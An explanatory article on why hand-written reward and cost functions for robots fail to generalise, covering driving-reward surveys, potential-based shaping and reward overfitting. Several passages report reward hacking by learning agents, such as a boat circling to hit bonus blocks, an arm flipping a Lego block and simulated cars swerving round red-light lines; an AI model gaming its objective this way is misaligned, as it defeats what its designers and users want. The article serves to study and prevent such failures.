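# Why hand-written objective functions for robots fail to generalise, and whether learning them from people helps

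## What is an objective function, and what does a robot do with one?

An objective function scores each possible behaviour of a robot, and the robot tries to find the behaviour with the best score. Robots need one because almost every task can be done in many ways. A delivery robot can reach the same door by hundreds of slightly different paths, and a robot arm can carry a cup across a table quickly or slowly, high or low, upright or tilted. Usually an engineer writes the function and then adjusts the numbers in it until the robot behaves well. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, described this hand tuning as by far the most common approach for mobile robots and counted it among the field's "black arts".

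### Trajectories, rewards and costs

At any moment, a robot and its surroundings are in some *state*, which includes the robot's position, speed and joint angles. The robot takes an *action*, such as a motor command, and a new state follows. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Chance events, such as a wheel slipping or a pedestrian turning, often affect what happens, so one policy can produce many trajectories. Engineers therefore judge a policy by the average score of its trajectories.

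Most objectives score each step of a trajectory. A *reward function* gives each step a number, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of these numbers, called the *return*. A *cost function* also gives each step a number, but the robot tries to minimise the sum. If each reward is the negative of the matching cost, the trajectory with the highest return also has the lowest total cost.

Whether people say "cost" or "reward" is mostly a matter of habit. Engineers who build planners tend to say "cost", while researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, say "reward". LaValle (2020), in *Terminology*, a page of a textbook on planning, remarks that reinforcement learning could be called "cost-based learning" if it used costs instead of rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list "utility" as another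 synonym for the score of a trajectory, and "fitness" as a closely related term.

Some returns give less weight to later rewards, which is called *discounting*. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the next. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds only about 1.2. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting. The intuitive reason is that cash now is better than cash later. The mathematical reason is that an infinite sum of rewards may not have a finite value unless the later ones shrink.

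### Planning with an objective and learning from one

A *planner* uses the objective while the robot is moving. One example is described in the manual for the *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, part of Nav2, a package of navigation software for wheeled robots. In the manual's example set-up, the program makes 2,000 random variations on its last plan and simulates each for 2.8 seconds, in 56 steps of 0.05 seconds. It then adds up the penalties for each variation and blends the variations into a single command, in which those with the lowest totals count most. It repeats this 30 times a second. A person has set the weight of each penalty: 5 for distance from the goal, 14 for straying from the planned path, 5 for driving backwards, and 1,000,000 for a collision.

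Reinforcement learning uses the objective earlier, during training. The robot, often a simulated one, tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm changes the policy to increase the average return. Once training ends, the policy can run without computing the reward. An engineer who then dislikes some behaviour has to retrain the policy after changing a weight in the objective, whereas a planner can use the new weight without retraining.

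### The weighted sum

Most hand-written objectives have the same form. The engineer picks some *features*, which are measured quantities such as distance to an obstacle, and gives each a *weight*, a number for how much that feature counts. The score of a trajectory τ is then

score(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

where φ₁(τ) is the total of the first feature along the trajectory, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this form for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee. Their features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person, and how upright the cup is. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) has the same sum as a cost, with extra features for the state in which the movement ends. It gives two reasons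 for preferring explicit features to a neural network: standard planning software can use the result directly, and a person can read it.

Real examples have more terms, and *HORIZON* (2026), a work on robot locomotion, lists 14 in the reward for a legged robot. Matching the commanded speed earns up to 1.25, vertical bouncing has a weight of −2.0, the wrong body height −5.0, and joint torque −0.0002. A weight multiplies a feature in that feature's own units, so a quantity with large values needs a small weight, and torque can still matter despite its tiny weight. This is one reason such lists are hard to judge by eye. The features can also be nonlinear functions of sensor measurements (the speed term in *HORIZON* is an exponential of the squared error), so a "linear" objective is linear only in its weights.

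Reward functions for humanoid robots often had 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which uses fewer than ten. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which language models write and revise the reward code. It found that most of the resulting functions are still weighted sums, and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

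### A rover, some grass and some bushes

Suppose a rover has to cross a field. Its cost function has two features, metres of grass and metres of bush. Grass costs 1 per metre and bush costs w per metre. The rover can go straight, over 10 m of grass and through 2 m of bush, or detour over 16 m of grass. The straight path costs 10 + 2w and the detour costs 16.

| Cost of bush per metre (w) | Straight path | Detour | Choice |
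|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | straight |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | straight |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | tie |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | detour |

The two paths tie at w = 3. The rover pushes through the bushes when w is lower and goes round them when it is higher. At w = 3, one metre of bush is as bad as three metres of grass. Only the ratio between the two weights matters here, so the paths would also tie with weights of 10 per metre for grass and 30 for bush.

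Discounting would lower the value of w at which the robot switches paths. At γ = 0.9 per metre, it drops to about 2.5 if the bushes are the last two metres of the straight path, because the extra metres of the detour come late and count for less. If the bushes come first, it drops to about 1.5. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the objective as the weights are, though the example leaves it out from here on.

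A rover's owners want it to arrive soon and undamaged. This is the *true task metric*, what designers or users want achieved as opposed to what the objective measures. Metres of bush matter to the owners only as a stand-in for the risk of damage. An objective that stands in for the true task metric and only partly agrees with it is a *proxy*. Silver and colleagues worked on a much larger version of the problem with Crusher, a vehicle for rough off-road ground, where one patch of terrain could have dozens of features. Nobody could look up the "right" trade-off between a ditch and a stretch of dense vegetation.

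### What it means for an objective to generalise

An objective generalises if the behaviour it scores best is still what people want when conditions differ from those in which the engineers tuned it. At least four things can differ, and an objective may generalise across some of these changes but not others.

The environment can be new while the features stay the same. Suppose the next field has the same bushes but a detour of 30 m. The two paths now tie at w = 10 instead of 3, so a weight that gave the right choice in the first field may give the wrong one here.

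The robot can also meet a feature that nobody put in the function. If the rover's function adds up only metres of grass and metres of bush, it gives no penalty for crossing a pond, and no value of w can fix this. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) states that any finite list of features leaves out part of what could matter to a person, even if a neural network replaces the weighted sum. A new environment and an unknown feature are both cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations used for design or training and those the robot meets in use.

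A different optimiser can change the rover's behaviour even if the field stays the same. Suppose w = 5 and the old planner considered only the two paths in the table. A better planner finds a third, 13 m of grass along the edge of a ravine. Its cost is 13, compared with 20 for the straight path and 16 for the detour, so the rover now drives along the edge. The objective already had this gap, but the old planner hadn't considered a path that exposed it. In learning robots, a new algorithm may also get stuck on a reward that an engineer tuned until the old one learned from it. Knox and colleagues want designers to judge a reward function separately from the algorithm that will optimise it, and they warn that tuning it to improve a learner's performance has unexamined consequences.

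Finally, different people can want different trade-offs. A rescue team might accept scratches to save a minute. The owner of a nursery, whose bushes are for sale, would not, and would want a far higher w for the same rover in the same field. Knox and colleagues make this argument about self-driving cars, where passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents all have a stake, and where values and driving culture vary by region. They suggest that accounting for these differences properly might take many reward functions, or one that receives the context as an input.

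### Wrong objective, poor optimisation or bad perception

A wrong objective is only one possible cause of a robot's misbehaviour. Suppose the right weight for bushes is 5, so that the rover should take the detour, but it drives through the bushes anyway. The engineer may have set w to 2, in which case the objective is wrong. Or w may be 5 but the planner never tried the detour, in which case the objective is right and the optimisation is poor. Or w may be 5 and the planner may work, but the rover mistook the bushes for grass in its camera images. The straight path then gets a cost of 12, as if it were 12 m of grass, and the rover correctly chooses it because that is lower than the cost of the detour.

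Silver and colleagues note that when a hand-tuned system fails, it is unclear whether to blame perception, planning or the cost function that links them. An engineer who has a correct map and knows the better path can find out by scoring both paths on that map. If the bad path has the lower cost, the cost function is wrong. If the better path does, the engineer can score both again using what the robot's sensors reported. If the bad path now has the lower cost, the fault is probably in perception; otherwise it is probably in the planner. In the field, people often lack the correct map, and sometimes they can't agree on the better path either.

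When a robot learns, a wrong objective is harder to tell apart from poor optimisation, because the reward affects how well the robot learns. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted both kinds of problem in rewards that two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. The robot got no useful signal from 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's, so both reward and success stayed near zero. Smaller shares, 10.4% and 4.7% respectively, let the robot collect a high reward while failing the task, which is called *reward hacking* and is clear evidence of a wrong objective. The lack of a useful signal is harder to interpret, because a reward given only for completing the task can match the true task metric perfectly, yet the robot can still learn nothing from it if it never completes the task by luck.

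*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats this as a trade-off, with rewards ranging from easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants, to well matched but hard to optimise. In one of its runs, a language model wrote eight rewards for the same button-pressing task, and the same algorithm trained on each for a million steps. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The success rate alone does not show whether the worst reward encouraged the wrong behaviour or just gave the algorithm too little guidance.

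None of this determines what number an engineer should assign to a metre of bush, and Silver and colleagues observe that people who drive well over rough ground are bad at describing their preferences. Researchers therefore propose that the robot infer its objective from what people do and choose, instead of having someone write down the numbers.

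## What mistakes do people make when they write one by hand?

The most detailed evidence comes from self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 publications in which a car learns to drive by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of the publications, they wrote to the researchers to ask for details that had been left out. The survey came out in 2021, with a journal version in 2023, but the reward functions date from 2017 to 2020.

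Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this does no harm | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 failed |
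| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | The trained car behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing features | Something that matters does not affect the score | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant features | Two features measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers tuned the reward until the learner did well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
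| Incomplete description | The publication omits the discount factor, step length or similar | 9 of 10 failed |

Only nine rewards went through the second and third checks because collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth one's task.

### Missing features and features counted twice

The rover's objective left out ponds, and driving rewards have similar gaps. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter on a drive: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Most of the ten rewards covered time, collisions and progress in some form, but all ten left out something else on the list. The count is uncertain because the list is their own working assumption, and deciding whether, say, a penalty on acceleration covers fuel takes judgment. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for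 Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer gap: nine of the publications they reviewed had no comfort term. They also criticise the simplest collision penalty, a fixed number, because it penalises a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

Engineers sometimes know what their objective function is missing but can't measure it. For example, passengers get frightened when a driver brakes later than they would have, even if the braking was safe. To measure this fear, Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for ratings, which are biased and a nuisance to collect, or checking whether they use the service again. Obeying the law is just as hard to measure, because the penalties for breaking it are fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a single scale.

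An omission can also be sensible in one place and wrong in another. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the system. The map uses the same symbol for stop signs and yield signs. Since yield signs are much more common there, they did not penalise cars for driving over either kind of line. They then tested the cars in CARLA, a driving simulator that counts running a stop sign as a violation, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

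The opposite mistake is to count something twice. Suppose an engineer sets a collision penalty of 10, with 8 for harm to other people and their property and 2 for repairs to the car. If the objective also has a feature for repair costs, the total penalty for the same crash is 12. If the engineer later raises the weight on repair costs to stop the car scraping kerbs, they also unintentionally raise the penalty for every crash. Knox and colleagues, who use these two features as their example, suggest splitting the collision penalty into its parts and deleting the part that another feature already covers.

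Overlapping terms are harder to spot in a long list. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) penalises abrupt steering changes in its preference-based objectives, and both fast steering changes and oscillating steering in its core reward. The overlap may be deliberate, but anyone who wants to know how much the objective discourages a sharp turn of the wheel has to add up three terms.

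### Rewarding a method instead of an outcome

Knox and colleagues point out that two standard textbooks advise writing objectives that measure what people want achieved, not how they think the robot should behave. But a robot that has just started learning may learn nothing if it is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so engineers add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour they think leads to success.

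The surveyed reward functions gave cars points for overtaking and for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for straying from the middle of the lane, turning the wheel, changing lanes and, in one case, having the turn signal on. These are all rules of thumb, and each can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied most closely had such terms. None of the eight publications separated these terms from the reward for the task itself, and only one discussed a harmful effect, which was that its racing cars took poor lines through bends because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

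Legitimate features can conflict too. A fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that if the weights are right, a car gives up fuel economy to avoid a crash, or the reverse, only when that makes the drive better overall. By contrast, a car that collects more shaping reward may be making the drive worse.

The classic case is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). In their first attempt, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their account in a 2016 set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

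### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Klassen illustrates the bicycle's problem with a robot that loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. An engineer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the robot is back where it started. If it repeats this often enough, it earns more than it would by going to the goal.

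The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher in states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example γ is 1 and each step forward raises the potential by 3. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so the round trip costs 2, as it did before the engineer added anything.

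The same cancellation happens on any route. Without discounting, the bonuses along a run from s₀ to s_T add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If all runs end at potential 0, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot did on the way. Adding the same number to the score of every run from a given start can't change which policy is best. The γ in the formula makes the terms cancel in the same way when later rewards count for less. The condition on the end of the run matters, though. If a crash ended a run at a higher potential than staying parked did, the bonus would favour crashing.

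Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

To choose a potential, an engineer can estimate the best return that the robot could still get from each state. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move had a reward of -1 and went as intended 80% of the time. Their estimate was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Shaping with a potential is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but not to help a robot find it faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but had the practical advantage that the results depended much less on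 the size of the shaping terms. If the original reward favours the wrong policy, the shaped reward will too.

### Wrong trade-offs

An objective can have all the right features and still weigh them badly. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions tested gave the crash a higher score.

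One of the seven, from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, shows how easily this happens. Its collision penalty was 10, twice the maximum speed reward of 5 per step. At ten steps per second, a car earning the maximum reward offsets that penalty in 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate that the drive that ends in a crash scores 601.5, while the parked car scores −50.

These estimates rest on assumptions about speed and route length, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the publications used. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where crashing hurts nobody. A car trained with a wrong ranking won't necessarily try to crash, since arriving safely scores higher still (1,225 in this example). The ranking matters when the car can't arrive safely. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle, where the penalty for waiting can grow until it exceeds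 the penalty for crashing.

Two of the nine rewards ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues applied a finer test to them. It asks how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let p be the share of drives that arrive safely, with the rest crashing halfway. At the *indifference point*, driving and parking have the same average score:

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

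Suppose an objective function gives a car up to 100 points for a 10 km route, in proportion to progress, subtracts 100 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. A safe arrival scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking have the same average score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3, or one safe arrival for every two crashes. Over those three trips the car drives 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, or 10 km per crash. Driving therefore scores better than parking if the car crashes less than once every 10 km.

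When the reward is proportional to distance, a crash penalty can be converted directly into distance. Here the reward is 10 per km, so a crash penalty of C cancels out C/10 km of progress.

| Crash penalty | Distance per crash at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 km |
| 1,000 | 100 km |
| 20,000 | 2,000 km |
| 5,000,000 | 500,000 km |

An engineer who would rather leave the car parked than let it crash more than once per 500,000 km needs a crash penalty of 5,000,000. That is 50,000 times the reward for the whole route, and few people would choose a number that large by instinct.

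Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Every reward would have favoured driving over staying put even at a higher crash rate than that. The strictest reward in the survey rated the two options equally at one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the teenagers' estimated rate. Its collision penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, or about 2,300 at the car's average speed. But a car that stayed put lost 120 over two minutes, while a successful drive lost only about 31, and the route was just 40 metres long.

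Writing an objective by hand is difficult partly because distance, time and injuries have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit, because governments have already put prices on some of these things. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but it would take more work to price a passenger's fright.

### Would a large penalty teach the car never to move?

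A car that has just started learning crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is 5,000,000, the car may correctly learn that, at its current skill, it scores better by not setting off, and then it never gets the practice it needs. This is a reasonable argument for small penalties, and Knox and colleagues discuss it at some length.

They reply that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car already drives. In the example above, a beginner that crashes once per km will drive only if the penalty is below 10. When it has improved to one crash per 1,000 km, any penalty below 10,000 will get it to drive. But the acceptable risk of a crash is set by the task and shouldn't change as the learner improves.

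So Knox and colleagues propose to fix the true collision penalty first and treat leniency as temporary shaping. Training would start with a small collision weight and raise it step by step to the true value. Engineers could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well. The reasoning is sound, but Knox and colleagues ran no experiment to show that a car can learn this way, and they leave that to others.

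### A sum where the goal is a conjunction

One mistake is to add up separate scores for goals that must all be met, because a high score on one can then make up for failure on another. Suppose a robot arm has to deliver a cup of coffee without spilling it, and the objective gives 50 points for reaching the table and 50 for keeping the cup upright. An arm that never moves gets half marks, as does one that spills the coffee and delivers an empty cup. Knox and colleagues note that driving may have the same problem, if success means reaching the destination without a collision. A large crash penalty hides the problem only up to a certain distance, because the reward for progress grows with distance while the penalty for one crash stays the same.

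Scoring 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for everything else would require both safety and arrival, but crashing and staying parked would both score 0. Any chance of arriving safely, however slim, would then be a reason to set off.

One compromise is to multiply the terms, as *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does. It multiplies the car's progress in each step by factors for lane position, direction, speed, comfort and so on. Each factor is between 0.1 and 1, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it into a penalty. If the car crashes or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, a fixed −5 replaces all the reward from that 3.2-second stretch. Progress therefore can't offset a crash within a stretch, but it still can over a whole drive if the rewards from each stretch are added up.

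Partial credit causes problems even with a single feature. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car has covered. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would average 0.5, and so would one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels, because being halfway to work is usually worse than being at home. How much worse depends on things the car is unlikely to know, such as whether a passenger going to a pharmacy wants a snack or urgently needs medicine.

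### Loopholes

Some mistakes go unnoticed until a robot scores well in a way nobody intended, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. A more capable optimiser is more likely to do this. Knox and colleagues think both names unfairly blame the robot, since it has optimised exactly what its designers gave it.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from various researchers when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a program steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners, where the aim was to finish a race quickly. As with the bicycle, the fault was in the shaping, which gave the program extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

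In another example, which didn't involve shaping, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that to rule this out, the objective would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. People don't think to specify these requirements until they see a robot stack blocks incorrectly.

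Some of the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained ran red lights without being penalised. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car received a penalty for crossing the line. These cars swerved into the oncoming lane, where there was no line, and drove round it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

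Knox and colleagues offer a way to check for a suspected loophole. An engineer takes the bad run, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and scores both versions. If the bad one scores higher, there is probably a loophole. Here the corrected car waits at the line and scores almost nothing, while the original is rewarded for making progress and is not penalised for running the light. A loophole may not show up in every system, though. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes Gigaflow, the simulator and training method that Sisask and colleagues were following. As far as they could tell, Gigaflow handled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its cars ran very few red lights.

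### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

More recent rewards cover more of what matters. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for the time gap to the car in front, the time left before a likely collision, and jerky movement. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) penalises speeding, hard acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration. But many terms still reward a method rather than a result. Sisask and colleagues, for example, reward cars for staying near the centre of the lane.

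The trade-offs have changed less in these two examples, which are not a systematic sample. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one, so this reward passes the first comparison. But cars in this simulator can carry on after a collision, so a completed trip with one crash scores 0.25, which also beats staying parked. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. Counting only those two terms, driving scores the same as staying parked at a rate of one crash per route length.

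*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle, and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. On these terms alone, the arrival reward and crash penalties cancel out on average at about one crash per 0.9 route lengths for crashes with vehicles, and one per 1.1 for crashes with pedestrians or cyclists.

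Sisask and colleagues tested their cars with the collision weight at its maximum, which gives a crash at 50 km/h a penalty of about 2.4. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the car makes up for a crash in roughly 0.7 km.

*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), by contrast, suggests a crash penalty of around 3,000. That penalty is less strict when the reward for each safe step is larger. At a reward of 1 per step and ten steps per second, a car would offset the penalty with five minutes of safe driving.

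A lenient reward doesn't always produce a dangerous driver. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* calls its reward minimalistic, yet according to Sisask and colleagues, the cars trained with it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they hit something or left the road. This is probably because a skilled driver seldom has to choose between arriving and not crashing, so even a small penalty is enough to make it avoid crashes.

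Sisask and colleagues have some direct evidence on this, because they gave each car its own random weights in training. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a car by chance. Raising the weight on leaving the road helped up to about 0.25 and made no difference beyond that. But these cars had perfect information about everything around them. A real car often can't tell whether the shape ahead is a plastic bag or a child and has to weigh a delay against a possible crash, so the size of the penalty probably matters more for real cars.

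## Why does an objective that passed its tests fail somewhere new?

Tests can rule out bad objectives, but usually more than one objective passes, and those that pass can lead to different behaviour in a situation nobody tested. The rover's first test field is the familiar one, with 10 m of grass and 2 m of bush on the straight path and a detour of 16 m. The owners want it to drive through, so w must be below 3, where the two paths tie. The second field has 4 m of bush, and there the owners want it to go round, so 10 + 4w must be more than 16 and w must be above 1.5. Any w between 1.5 and 3 passes both tests.

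Every weight between 1.5 and 3 passes both tests. Suppose one engineer chooses 1.6 and another chooses 2.9, and their rovers reach a field with 2 m of bush and a detour of only 14 m.

| Field | Weight at which the paths tie | Rover with w = 1.6 | Rover with w = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 2 m of bush, 16 m detour | 3 | through | through |
| Test: 4 m of bush, 16 m detour | 1.5 | round | round |
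| New: 2 m of bush, 14 m detour | 2 | through (13.2 against 14) | round (15.8 against 14) |

At most one of them does what the owners want, and the test results give no hint which.

Another test narrows the range of possible weights only if its two paths tie at a weight inside that range. With g metres of grass and b metres of bush on the straight path and a detour of d metres, the paths tie at w = (d − g)/b. A hundred more fields that tie at 5 or above would add nothing, because every weight between 1.5 and 3 sends the rover through the bushes in all of them. An engineer setting a single weight could close in on the right value by choosing fields that tie near the middle of the range. But with dozens of features, as Crusher had, each test constrains only a combination of weights.

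Water is a harder case. The rover's function leaves it out, and none of the test fields had any, so the function would have passed the tests with any penalty per metre of water, from zero to a million.

A weight can also work in testing because of a condition that doesn't hold elsewhere. Perhaps the bushes in the test fields were soft, and driving through 2 m of them did little harm. If the bushes in the next valley hide rocks, the rover measures the same 2 m and computes the same cost, but the risk of damage is much higher.

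### Reward overfitting

The two rover weights did equally well in the tests, so choosing the wrong one was bad luck. But tuning can favour the wrong objective, because an objective can do slightly better in the tests and much worse elsewhere. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this *reward overfitting*.

Their definition starts from the true task metric, written M(τ) for a trajectory τ. A *learning context* is everything apart from the reward that goes into training: the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. Let D be the whole range of contexts that matter and D₁ the few in which the designer tested. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

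average M with r₁ in D₁ > average M with r₂ in D₁

average M with r₁ in D < average M with r₂ in D

Each average is over trajectories of the trained policies. Booth and colleagues adapted the definition from ordinary machine learning, where a model overfits if it performs better than another model on the training data but worse on data in general.

A context includes both an environment and an algorithm, so a reward can overfit to either. If an engineer tunes a reward on one map, the behaviour that maximises it may be wrong on other maps, and a better algorithm will not help. Testing on more maps exposes this problem. If an engineer tunes a reward until one algorithm learns well from it, another algorithm may learn nothing from it, even if the reward describes the task correctly on every map. Exposing that problem requires testing with more algorithms.

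### 5,196 rewards for one small task

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent has 200 steps, and in each it can eat, drink or move in one of four directions. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water removes its thirst, which returns with 10% probability on each step. The true task metric is the number of steps in which the agent isn't hungry, so a good agent goes back and forth between food and water.

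A reward for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues picked each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped some rewards that obviously favoured drinking all day, which left 5,196. They trained an agent on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ten times per setting, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed over all of training.

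They then changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, tau was 0.07. Leaving ties aside, a reward that beat another at 0.99 had only a 53.5% chance of beating it at 0.8. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm adjusts its estimates after each experience, gave a tau of 0.11.

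The same reward could do well in one setting and badly in the other. Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times each. One reward averaged about 94,000 fed steps out of a possible 400,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

The low correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The discount factor is part of the objective, so changing it changes what the agent should do as well as how it learns. Noise across the ten runs per reward also pulls tau towards zero. And fed steps during training measure how fast an agent learns as well as how well it behaves in the end. But the learning rate isn't part of the objective, and the rankings agreed hardly any better when only that changed.

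The result also holds for sensible rewards. Booth and colleagues compared four learning algorithms using 107 rewards that experts had written and that were correct at least in easy layouts. Across the six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With so few rewards, most of these values are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agents trained on one of the rewards averaged about 139,000 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 with the A2C algorithm, over 30 further runs of 5,000 episodes each.

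If a research team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival may lose only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two versions of the reward, one that states the task and one that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn it.

### Thirty experts and the same four numbers

The expert rewards came from a study with 30 people who had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The ten best entries won a $10 bonus. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

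Food and water moved to new random corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. Booth and colleagues tested this by computing the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so that a learning algorithm's failures couldn't affect the result, and counting the steps the agent spent fed. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to as many fed steps as the true metric did. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) did. Participants tried about four rewards each, so they had probably tested many of the submitted rewards on only one or two layouts.

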